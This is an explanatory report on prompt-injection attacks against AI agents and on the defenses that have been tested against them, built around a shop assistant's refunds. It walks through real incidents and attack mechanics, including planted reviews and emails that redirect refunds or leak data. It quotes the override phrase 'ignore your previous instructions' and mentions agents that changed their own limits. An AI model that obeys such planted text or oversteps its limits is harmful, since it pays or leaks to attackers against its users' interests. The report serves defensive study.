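Meta wrote in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blamed a separate part of the code, which failed to check that the email address belonged to the account, so the system sent a password-reset link to whatever address the requester had given.

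Meta's description is defensible because the fault was in ordinary software, which could also have prevented it. The recovery system was a confused deputy even if the model did exactly what its developers intended. The check could not rely on a login session, as the shop's can, because people who need account recovery are locked out. The main evidence of ownership was the email address already on file, which the code did not use.

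Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the abuse and canceled the reset links. It promised to repair the check before turning the tool back on. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported that takeovers continued for a day after Meta called the problem resolved. The attack failed against accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

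The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 affected people. This is an upper limit because Meta could not always tell attackers from owners who had used the tool legitimately.

### How the cases compare

| Product | How access grew | Where the attacker received it | Would limiting the assistant to the requester's permissions have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
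| Microsoft 365 Copilot | From reading data to sending it out | The attacker's server | No |
| Gemini | From reading a calendar to writing in it | A calendar event | No |
| ChatGPT | From one service to others, and from one session to later ones | The attacker's server | No |
| Supabase | From one table to the whole database | A support ticket | Only if the developer had fewer permissions than the credential |
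| ServiceNow | From a junior user's rights to an administrator's | A support ticket | No |
| Instagram recovery | From requesting a reset to controlling the account | An email inbox | Yes |

As the theory predicts, the last column shows that limiting permissions this way rarely stops planted text. Blocking internet access would not have been enough either, because in the Gemini, Supabase and ServiceNow cases the attacker collected the data inside the product, from a place they already had permission to read.

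Willison calls the combination behind these leaks the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted text, and a way to communicate with the outside. A rough count shows how quickly new connections add to the risk. If attackers can plant text in p places, the assistant can read d private sources, and attackers can collect data in c places, then

possible leak routes = p × d × c.

Suppose the shop's assistant reads reviews and product descriptions, has access to the order database, and can leak data through images or public replies. That gives 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 routes for an attack. Connecting the shop's support inbox adds one to each factor, because attackers can plant text there, it holds private messages, and the assistant can send replies from it. There are then 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 routes. Some may not work in practice, but the developer has to consider all of them. Removing all the untrusted text,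 all the private data, or all the ways to send data out would close every route.

Willison's three conditions cover only leaks. An assistant that reads a planted review can file unwanted refund requests without having any way to send data out. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) that researchers have shown attacks that work with only two of the three conditions. Fogel also notes that agents have sometimes been able to change their own limits.

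### When vendors decline to fix something

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI treated the problems reported in their assistants as flaws and fixed them centrally, so users did not have to do anything. Supabase and ServiceNow mostly gave their customers advice. That can be reasonable when the dangerous feature is also useful, since a developer may want an assistant that can edit the database. But each customer then has to learn about the problem and change the settings, and many will keep the defaults.

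Companies sometimes disagree about what counts as a flaw. In January 2026, the security company XM Cyber reported that someone with minimal permissions could take control of highly privileged accounts in Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI. Google replied that the services were "working as intended", according to The Hacker News.

Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a dispute over coding assistants. The security company Forever Security found that a file in a malicious project could read other files on the developer's computer. Anthropic and Microsoft declined the reports because their products first ask the developer whether to trust the project. Anthropic then accepted a report that another company, Noma Security, filed a day later. Gal Weizman of Forever argued that the trust prompt gives no protection in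 practice because everyone accepts it, since the assistant is unusable otherwise.

Weizman's argument is stronger. A person can give meaningful consent only if they know what they are allowing and have a realistic alternative. "Trust this project" does not obviously mean "let this project read my passwords". The vendors could reply, with some truth, that no software can protect people who run code from strangers, but the developer in Forever's attack had only clicked a link to what looked like a report.

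### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Researchers choose which products to attack and publish the attacks that work, so readers don't know how many attempts failed or how many products resisted. ReLeak used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts, which makes it easy to keep trying until something succeeds. Radware told OpenAI that its attack worked 100% of the time, but this was after Radware had refined the attack to make it work, and it did not publish the number of attempts. Several of these companies also sell protection against the attacks they describe. This does not make the demonstrations wrong, but it gives the companies little reason to publicize products that resisted the attacks.

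It is unclear what counts as a single case. ReLeak could be one case or three, and the Instagram takeovers could be one or 20,225. Two of ReLeak's three entries in the public vulnerability catalog were still blank when Infosecurity Magazine reported on it, and behavior that a vendor calls intended may never get an entry.

Some databases also record demonstrations as attacks. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) stated that data thefts had occurred before OpenAI's fix, although Radware describes only its own tests. The AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted catalog of agents, more carefully labeled the ServiceNow report as risk research rather than an incident.

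A vendor's statement that it knows of no victims is useful but fairly weak evidence that there were none. The EchoLeak email included an instruction not to mention the email in the reply, so an employee would have had little reason to suspect anything, and only someone with Microsoft's logs could have looked for the requests. The Instagram attacks were much more conspicuous, because people lost control of their accounts, but according to the dates in Maine's notice, they went on for 44 days before Meta discovered them.

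## Experiments with model resistance and checks on each action

A planted product review can harm the shop only if the model follows the review's instructions and the server then runs the resulting call. The shop can choose a model trained to resist such instructions, check every call before running it, or do both. Researchers have tested both protections, which fail in different ways.

### Training models to rank instructions

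Companies train models to rank instructions by who wrote them. OpenAI's order is

system > developer > user > tool.

The system level belongs to the company that provides the model. In the shop's case, the shop is the developer and the customer is the user. Anything a tool returns, including product reviews, ranks last. This method of ranking instructions dates from a 2024 proposal with three levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares training on three levels with five and finds a trade-off between them.

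*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the ranking as a procedure that starts with every possible response and works down the levels. At each level, the procedure keeps only the responses that satisfy that level's instructions. If none would remain, it ignores those instructions and moves on. For example, if the shop forbids discussing other people's orders and a customer asks about a neighbor's, no response can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the customer's request.

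Read literally, this rule does little about planted text that doesn't conflict with the model's other instructions. In the earlier example, a review asks for refunds on all the reader's orders. The assistant could request those refunds while still answering the customer's question and staying within the customer's own orders, so under the rule it would obey the review. The shop can create a conflict by telling the model to ignore instructions in reviews.

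Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the ranking by rewarding it for correct responses. The tasks were simple, such as never revealing a PIN, so that failures would come from the conflict between instructions and not from the difficulty of the task. Another model wrote the conflicting messages, tried them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them, which made the attacks harder to resist as training went on. A short program graded each response.

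The trained model's average score on 16 tests of resistance rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On an internal OpenAI test of planted instructions, its score rose from 44% to 100%. The gain was smaller when people could adapt their attacks. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack the models, with bounties for success. These attackers broke the original model's rules in 36.2% of tasks and the trained model's in 11.7%, or 7.1% when a second model also reviewed the responses. The tasks tested rules such as keeping a PIN secret and involved no tool calls, so these rates don't measure harmful actions.

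The training reduced the model's abilities only slightly. Scores in science and mathematics stayed about the same, but the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%. The training also had to include harmless requests that only looked forbidden. Without them, the score for not refusing harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

Ranking by source also depends on the application labeling each source correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained this way gives text more influence once it has a privileged label. If the shop's software pasted customer reviews into the developer's message, this training would make the assistant more likely to obey instructions in the reviews.

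### Injection results from 2026 system cards

System cards are reports on capabilities and safety that companies publish with their models. Several from 2026 include results for prompt injection.

A model's resistance to attack can vary widely with its task. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

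These figures also show a limit of treating attempts as independent. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the success rate would reach

1 − 0.822⁸ ≈ 79%

after only eight attempts. It took about 200, so some situations were probably much harder to attack than others. Repeated attempts still help an attacker a great deal, but less than the simple formula predicts.

OpenAI's updated card for GPT-5.6 separates direct attacks, which come from the user, from indirect attacks, which are planted in material the model reads. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the version called Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find such attacks. Indirect attacks succeeded more often, at average rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. That is impressive resistance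 to a strong attacker, but a shop would not accept a payment system that let through 3.77% of attempted frauds.

Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 achieved the best result up to that time on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, and that Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6. Newer models seem to be improving, but companies test with different tasks and attackers, so their percentages are not comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings. Similarly, an injection test in which no attack succeeds does not establish that a model will resist attacks elsewhere.

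### A test of 27 models

A shop that handles thousands of chats a day may choose a cheaper model over the one with the best system card results. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (June 2026) reported results for 12 low-cost models and 15 flagships under attacks that presented an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the low-cost models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials and the flagships in 18.9%.

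Both groups had outliers with high rates, so a model's price is a poor predictor of its resistance. Two of the cheaper models, gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air, made the attempt every time, while the flagship gemini-3.1-pro-preview never did. The paper gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups.

The wording of the attack also had a large effect. In a separate comparison, mistral-large attempted the unauthorized action in 2.7% of trials when the attack was crude, but in 45.9% when it looked like part of the task. For glm-4.7, the rate rose from 28.3% to 100%. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, was an exception in Spanish, where its rate fell from 24% to 4%, perhaps because of how the test parsed its output. A company that tested its assistant only with crude attacks such as "ignore your previous instructions" could badly underestimate the risk.

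A trial counted as a success for the attacker if the model issued an unauthorized call or revealed a secret marker planted for the test, even though the test environment blocked any real effect. The scenarios also came from one researcher and lasted a single turn, so 60.3% is not the share of attacks that would succeed against a deployed shop.

Attackers who can adapt to a model-level defense have generally broken it, even when it did well against fixed sets of attacks. The shop therefore still needs its other protections, although training reduces how often they have to stop an attack.

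### Encoding output and restricting its format

The simplest protection outside the model is to encode its output for the place where it is going. Before displaying a reply on a web page, the server can replace each `<` with `&lt;`, so that the browser shows a script as text instead of running it. This encoding would not help if the shop exported the same reply to a spreadsheet, where a cell that starts with `=` could become a formula. Parameterized queries give similar protection for database values.

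The server can also restrict the format of a tool call. For example, it could require an order number to be a whole number, an amount to be positive, and an account identifier to match the payment service's format. These checks stop text from escaping its intended field and catch some of the model's errors.

Now suppose a review persuades the assistant to produce this call:

```
issue_refund(order=20417, amount=45.00, account="acct_5521")
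```

Every value has the correct format, and none contains characters that need encoding. If `acct_5521` belongs to the reviewer, the shop will still pay the wrong person. To prevent this, the server needs a record of which account should receive the money.

### What common frameworks check by default

Mellafe Zuvic looked for this check in the public code of three popular toolkits: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools the model can use, but by default none of them checks whether a call with particular values is allowed.

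LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually validates the form of the input, and runs it. Developers must add any human approval step themselves. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and passes along the model's values. If the tool does not exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model but does not record a security event. Stripe's toolkit limits the available actions and uses a key with restricted permissions, but within those limits it forwards the amount and customer the model supplies. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote server, which might make further checks.

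To demonstrate the problem, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call against a simulated payment system, and the account changed. A similar demonstration worked with LlamaIndex. A fixed call is a fair way to test what a framework does after the model has been fooled.

*Delegation Without Trust*, whose authors work for a company that sells authorization software, reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. The researchers ran the attack in LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. They found that the MCP specification gives partial protection by tying each access token to one server. This stops a stolen token from working on another server but does not check whether a refund goes to the right account.

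A framework cannot determine who owns order 20417, and these frameworks are not presented as making such decisions, so it would be unfair to call the missing check a bug. But they could require developers to supply a rule before connecting a tool that moves money. That default would be fail-safe, because a refund tool without a rule would not issue any refunds.

### ScopeGate's five stages

Mellafe Zuvic also built ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and the tools and applies complete mediation to the model's calls. Suppose the shop decides to let its assistant grant refunds of up to $100 on the customer's own orders, paid to an account the customer has used before. ScopeGate would handle each refund in five stages:

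1. **Scope.** The refund tool must appear in the shop's policy. ScopeGate refuses a tool that is missing from the policy, including one with a slightly misspelled name.
2. **Authorization.** Each restricted value must be on its approved list. Here the lists contain the customer's three orders and the accounts that paid for them, so `acct_5521` fails.
3. **Money ceiling.** The amount must be an ordinary number from 0 to 100.
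4. **Idempotency.** The shop's server must supply a key that identifies this refund, so that the payment service can recognize a repeat and avoid paying twice.
5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate refuses any call that has not passed every earlier stage, and treats an error during checking as a refusal.

The model has no part in the decision and cannot change the lists. The shop's server would fill them from the order database when the customer logs in.

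These stages still leave some work for the developer. ScopeGate checks each value separately, so if a customer paid for two orders with different cards, it would allow a refund for one order to go to the card used for the other. The shop can avoid this by removing the account from the tool and having the server look it up from the order. The ceiling also applies to each call separately, so two $80 refunds on the same order would both pass if the server gave them different keys and the shop didn't limit the total.

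Mellafe Zuvic tried to bypass ScopeGate with 48 fixed inputs, including invisible characters, look-alike letters, altered tool names and strange amounts. ScopeGate allowed none of them. In an adaptive test, another model made 40 attempts, receiving ScopeGate's reasons for refusing before it tried again. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorized attempts. Of the rest, nine were malformed and two were harmless. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all 10 legitimate calls.

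The fixed inputs exposed a bug in an earlier version, which refused any amount greater than the ceiling. The special value NaN, meaning "not a number", passed this check because a "greater than" comparison with NaN is always false. The current version requires the amount to be finite and within the range.

It is not very surprising that the remaining attacks failed, because an attacker's account is either on the list or not. The test of legitimate calls is more informative about whether a shop could use ScopeGate, but 10 calls are far too few. Even if ScopeGate wrongly refused 26% of legitimate calls, it would have about a 5% chance of refusing none of the 10. Real customers would also ask for things that the policy's author had not anticipated.

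### Progent's rules for each task

A fixed policy has to allow everything that any customer might reasonably want. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, try to allow only what the current task needs. Their system, Progent, uses rules about tools and their values. If a customer asks where order 20417 is, a simplified policy might be:

```
allow look_up_order when order == 20417
forbid issue_refund
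```

Progent applies rules that forbid calls first and refuses any call that matches no rule. It normally sends the model an explanation with the refusal, so the assistant can continue with the customer's task.

A language model writes the initial policy using only the user's request and the list of tools. As the agent works, it may turn out to need something the policy doesn't cover. The policy-writing model can then propose a change based on tool results, which could include planted text.

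Progent checks each change with an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other policy change counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes more permissions than it adds. A fooled model can therefore propose adding permission to issue refunds, but it cannot add that permission without approval.

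Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking and travel tasks, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, which has ten kinds of agents, it reduced the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on Agent Security Bench involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of useful ones.

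To simulate a careless user, the researchers set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, so the guarantee about expansions did not produce these results. The protection must have come from the policies and from the policy-writing model not being fooled too often. The initial policy alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%, which suggests that the user's request usually contains enough information to rule out the attacker's action.

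Refusing every expansion of the initial policy was safer still, but agents completed fewer tasks than when expansions were approved. This is because the permissions needed for some requests, such as doing everything on a to-do list in an email, are not clear from the request alone.

Progent also made attacks less successful against models that already resisted injection. For Claude Sonnet 4, it reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. This is good evidence for combining a resistant model with a check outside it. Attacks designed to manipulate the policy updates raised the success rate only slightly, but Shi and colleagues tested just three kinds.

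### MiniScope's smallest set of permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) avoids having a model choose permissions. It works with OAuth, a standard that lets one application use another on a person's behalf without learning the person's password. Services divide their functions, or methods, into OAuth scopes. A scope might let an application read calendar events, or both read and change them.

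The agent first submits a plan of the methods it wants to call. MiniScope then finds the scopes that cover the plan at the lowest total cost. In the paper's version, the cost of a scope is the number of methods it allows. If x is 1 for a chosen scope and 0 for the others, MiniScope minimizes

Σ cost(scope) × x(scope),

subject to the condition that at least one chosen scope covers each method in the plan.

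Suppose the shop's assistant needs to look up an order and a return. An "orders" scope allows three methods, including the order lookup. A "returns" scope also allows three, including the return lookup, and a "support" scope allows four, including both lookups. Picking the narrowest scope for each method would give the assistant "orders" and "returns", whose method counts add up to six. MiniScope would pick "support", which allows only four. Such overlaps are common. Google Calendar, for example, offers more than one way to get permission for 24 of its 37 methods.

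After choosing the scopes, MiniScope asks the user to approve any that the agent does not already have. It then checks every call against the approved scopes. The agent never receives the user's actual credentials, so it cannot submit a harmless plan and then use the credentials for something else.

MiniScope counts the methods a scope allows without considering how much damage each can do, so the scope it ranks as smallest is not always the safest. It would rank a scope that allows reading and deleting as smaller than one that allows four kinds of reading. Developers can supply a different formula, but someone has to decide how many reads are as bad as one deletion. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also notes that MiniScope does not address whether the best answer is unique. When neither of two scopes contains the other, "least privilege" may not identify a single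 choice.

MiniScope also ignores which resources a scope covers. Google Calendar has one scope for reading public events and another for reading events the user owns. Both allow the same methods, so MiniScope treats them as equivalent, though most people would care about the difference.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on the published permissions of ten services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, with requests written by a language model. They did not measure attack success or how many tasks agents completed. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time.

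They also used it to examine ChatGPT's and Claude's connections to outside services, and found six with more permissions than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's connection to Gmail could call 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. It had permission to change and delete emails, though its advertised function was only to read them.

| | Progent | MiniScope |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Tools and the values in each call | Groups of methods |
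| Who sets the limits | A model proposes rules, and someone approves expansions | A solver selects scopes, and the user approves them |
| Tested on | AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench | Published permissions of ten services |
| Security result | Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% | Smallest set of scopes under its cost formula; no attack test |
| Effect on completed tasks | Little or none | Not measured |

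There is much better evidence that Progent stops attacks than that MiniScope does, and Progent's control over the values in a tool call matters in practice. If a user asks an agent to reply to an email, MiniScope may ask for permission to send messages. Once the user approves, planted text could get the agent to send a message to an attacker. Progent could restrict the recipient. MiniScope's advantage is that it doesn't rely on a model to judge which permissions a plan needs.

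### Who should write the policy

Mellafe Zuvic takes the strictest position, that no part of a policy should come from a model, even when developers prepare the policy in advance. Otherwise the weakness that corrupts a tool call might also corrupt the rule meant to stop it. This is sensible for a rule about which accounts may receive refunds, because the shop already has a reliable list of them. It is less practical for rules that must cover every possible request to an office assistant.

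There is good evidence that models make mistakes when choosing permissions, even without an attacker. Zhu and colleagues gave five models the list of permissions and the agent's plan, and asked each for the smallest sufficient set. The proprietary models matched MiniScope's answer for 70% to 83% of requests, and the open models for 20% to 34%. Most of the proprietary models' errors granted too much access. GPT-5's choices allowed up to 1.12 times as many methods as MiniScope's on average, and Qwen3-30B's up to 2.19 times as many. Newer models would probably do better.

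Models can also grant too few permissions. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed while granting sensitive ones that it didn't need. Telling such a model to be more cautious would not fix both errors, and could make it leave out even more of the needed permissions.

Model-written policies can still be useful, as Progent's results on AgentDojo show, if they only narrow what people have already allowed. The shop could write a permanent rule that refunds must go to the account that paid for the order. A model could then restrict one conversation to order 20417. If the model made a mistake, the customer might be refused unnecessarily or have somewhat more access than the task needed, but the refund could not go to a stranger.

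Progent supports permanent rules as well as rules for each task. If the permanent policy doesn't mention a call, the task policy decides, and it may allow the call. The algorithm therefore does not quite guarantee Shi and colleagues' claim that the combination never allows more than the permanent policy does. A developer who wants a firm limit has to forbid the dangerous calls explicitly. A permanent rule that allows something also takes precedence over task rules, so a model cannot narrow it. If the shop permanently allowed all order lookups, a task rule limiting them to order 20417 would have no effect.

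*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the more general criticism that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies. It also warns that planted text could cause an update to loosen the policies. The solver can detect that a policy has become looser, but not whether the user's task justifies the change, so someone still has to decide that.

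### What human approval adds

Progent reports that attack success on AgentDojo fell from 1.0% to 0% when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer could ignore most updates. But the experiment assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would reject a malicious address and never allow payments to arbitrary recipients. It doesn't show how well approval would work with a tired or less careful reviewer.

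Users may have to approve actions often. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of requests to a Gmail assistant, roughly 500 in total. They report that users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on their habits, or about one to three a day. A user who always chose "Always allow" soon stopped seeing prompts and so had no further chance to notice an attack. The users were simulated too, so the experiment did not measure how carefully people read the prompts.

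Frequent approval prompts give people a reason to stop reading them. If one request in 1,000 is malicious, someone who approves everything will be right 99.9% of the time, so their experience will suggest that reading the prompts is a waste of time. Grouping permissions reduces the number of prompts. In the Gmail simulation, a user played by a language model had to confirm a quarter as many requests under MiniScope as under a system that required confirmation for each method separately. But a prompt for a whole group gives the user less information about what will happen.

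Zhu and colleagues give an example where approval works well. A user asks an agent to reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterward. MiniScope asks for permission to send and delete messages. The user notices that deletion was not part of the request and refuses. The attack fails, but the task also stops, so the agent never sends the reply. Surapani and colleagues recommend counting such drawbacks, including wrongful refusals and the burden on users, as well as the attacks prevented.

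Who approves an action also matters. A customer can protect themselves against a planted review by confirming each action, but this does not protect the shop from a customer who wants an improper refund, because that customer would click "yes". To prevent that, the shop needs a fixed rule or approval from a member of staff.

The server could reasonably grant small refunds to the original account automatically, refuse payments to other accounts, and send large refunds to staff. Staff would then review only a few cases and would see the order, amount and recipient for each. The threshold for review should depend partly on how many cases they can examine properly.

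### Harmful actions that the rules allow

Shi and colleagues left out of their Progent tests two AgentDojo attacks that steer a travel agent toward a different, legitimate hotel. They argue that someone who controls the hotel's information could lie about the hotel, which would fool a person too. Excluding these attacks from a test of permissions is fair, but a successful one would still put users in the wrong hotel.

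The same thing could happen in the shop. A customer asks whether they can still return order 20417, and text in a review leads the assistant to request the refund immediately. The order belongs to the customer, the amount is correct, and the money would go back to the right card. ScopeGate would allow the request if the shop's policy did. Progent might allow it too, because a question about returns could reasonably lead to a refund request. Under MiniScope, the customer may already have approved refund requests for the whole session. A confirmation showing the exact action could still prevent the refund, since the customer knows they only asked a question.

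## Experiments with designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Checking that an order belongs to the logged-in customer doesn't show whether the customer or a stranger's review prompted the refund. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. Researchers have built several systems on this principle. They assume that any model may obey planted text, so they limit what the model that reads it can do.

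### What AgentDojo measures

Most tests of these systems use a benchmark from Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues' *AgentDojo* (2024). It simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank, and gives an agent tools for each. The first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as emailing a security code to the attacker. Pairing each task with each goal in the same setting gives

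40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 test cases.

The benchmark has since grown to over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

In each case, AgentDojo hides the attacker's instructions in something the agent has to read for its task, such as an email. Ordinary code then checks the output and the simulated accounts to see whether the agent took actions such as sending a message or transferring money. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a model as the judge because the planted text might fool it too.

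AgentDojo reports three numbers: the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task correctly despite an attack, and the attack success rate. An attack succeeds only if the agent achieves the attacker's goal in the simulation. The first two numbers matter because an agent that refuses to do anything would have an attack success rate of zero.

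AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed, which is a serious weakness when testing defenses that rely on a model noticing an attack. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes researchers who kept revising their attacks against 12 published defenses. The attacks got past most of the defenses over 90% of the time, although attack success had originally been reported as near zero for most of them. A design that keeps planted text away from the model that acts is less vulnerable to revised attacks, because rewording the text does not help it reach that model. For such a design, AgentDojo is most useful for finding mistakes in the software and counting the tasks the agent can still complete.

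### The two-model pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into a privileged model, which takes the user's request and can call tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller passes work between them.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores it under the name `$VAR1`. The privileged model sees only that name. It asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then tells the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the text.

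An instruction in the email cannot add a tool call, because the model that calls tools never reads the email. As an exception, Willison allowed the quarantined model to pass on an answer if the controller first checked that it belonged to a fixed set of categories.

Willison did not test the proposal or measure its overhead, though each piece of untrusted text needs at least one extra model call. He called it "pretty bad" because it would make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. *ORBIT* (2026) includes a version that deliberately lets untrusted text reach the privileged model, as a summary written by the quarantined model. The quarantined model is prompted to leave out anything that looks like an instruction, so the protection depends on it following that prompt.

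An attacker can exploit the pattern even when developers build it correctly. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes an example from researchers at Google DeepMind. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address. Text planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so the assistant follows the plan but sends the document to the attacker.

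*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a machine-checked analysis, gives a similar example. The quarantined model copies private notes into an email reply, and the privileged model's unchanged plan sends the reply.

### CaMeL's labels

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) closes this gap by keeping a record of where each value came from. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and passes untrusted text to a quarantined model when the program includes that step.

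Each value carries labels that record its sources and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but they describe data, whereas Hardy's capabilities grant access to a resource. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, an ordinary function that examines the labels and decides whether to allow the call.

CaMeL therefore protects both the choice of actions and the values they use, but only to the extent that its policies cover them. It relies on a trustworthy user request, correct labels, and a suitable policy written for each sensitive tool.

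### One refund, followed from email to decision

Suppose the shop gives its staff an assistant that can read the support inbox. Ana placed order 20417 and paid $45 by card. An email arrives in her name, saying her card is closed and asking for a refund to account `acct_5521`. An employee tells the assistant, "Refund order 20417 as the latest email about it asks."

The privileged model has seen only the employee's sentence and the list of tools. It writes this program:

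```
email   = latest_email(about=20417)
order   = look_up_order(20417)
account = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Which account should receive the refund?", email)
issue_refund(order=20417, amount=order.total, account=account)
```

The shop's policy requires every value in a refund to come from the employee or the order database. Here are the labels when the program reaches its last line:

| Value | Source | Allowed in a refund? |
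|---|---|---|
| `20417` | The employee's request | Yes |
| `order.total`, which is $45 | The order database | Yes |
| `email` | Whoever sent the email | No |
| `account`, which is `acct_5521` | The quarantined model's answer, based on the email | No |

The first three steps run because the policy allows reading. The interpreter blocks the fourth step, the refund, because the account came from the email. The shop could instead have the interpreter show the employee the account and ask for approval.

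If the program had used the card recorded in the order database, all three values would have passed and the $45 would have gone to Ana's card. A hidden instruction in the email to refund order 20418 would have had no effect, because the program was complete before any model read the email. Under the two-model pattern without labels, the controller would have filled in `acct_5521` and paid it.

The labels for readers matter if the assistant also replies to the email. Suppose the reply quotes both the email and the order record. Staff and the sender may read the email, and staff and Ana may read the order record. Only someone who may read both may read the reply:

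{staff, sender} ∩ {staff, Ana}.

If Ana sent the email, she is in both sets and the reply can go out. If a stranger sent it, only staff are in both sets and the interpreter blocks the reply. This works only if the shop can reliably identify the sender, since anyone can type Ana's name.

The refund policy blocks Ana's request even if she really wrote the email and her card is closed. The labels show only that the account number came from an email, so an employee would have to confirm it with her some other way.

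### CaMeL's results and its successors

CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without defenses, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). *AutoDojo* (2026) later tested CaMeL and another defense, DRIFT, with several newer models on three of AgentDojo's four settings. In nine combinations of defense and model, agents completed between 26.3% and 66.7% of tasks when nobody attacked, and attacks succeeded at most 6.4% of the time. An undefended Gemini-2.5-Flash completed 63.2% of tasks, but one set of attacks against it succeeded half the time.

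*MetaPermit* (2026) examined why CaMeL leaves tasks unfinished. CaMeL's privileged model has to write a complete, valid program without seeing any of the data, and some models do this much less reliably than others. The program often ran without errors but stopped too early, for example by returning a list of emails when the user had asked a question about them.

The model also needs to be told in advance what each tool's output will look like. AgentDojo's tool descriptions don't include this, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, had to add it to get reasonable results. The original CaMeL evaluation also added it. Writing these descriptions takes a modest amount of work for a shop with ten tools, but more for a user who connects new services every week.

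In the median case on AgentDojo, CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as ordinary tool calling, according to Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *Agent-Sentry* (2026) calls it impractical to run CaMeL on a test set several times larger than AgentDojo. Using a smaller quarantined model could reduce the computation needed, because extracting an address is easier than writing a program. Willison notes that such a model might run on the user's own computer, which would also keep private data away from the company that provides the larger model.

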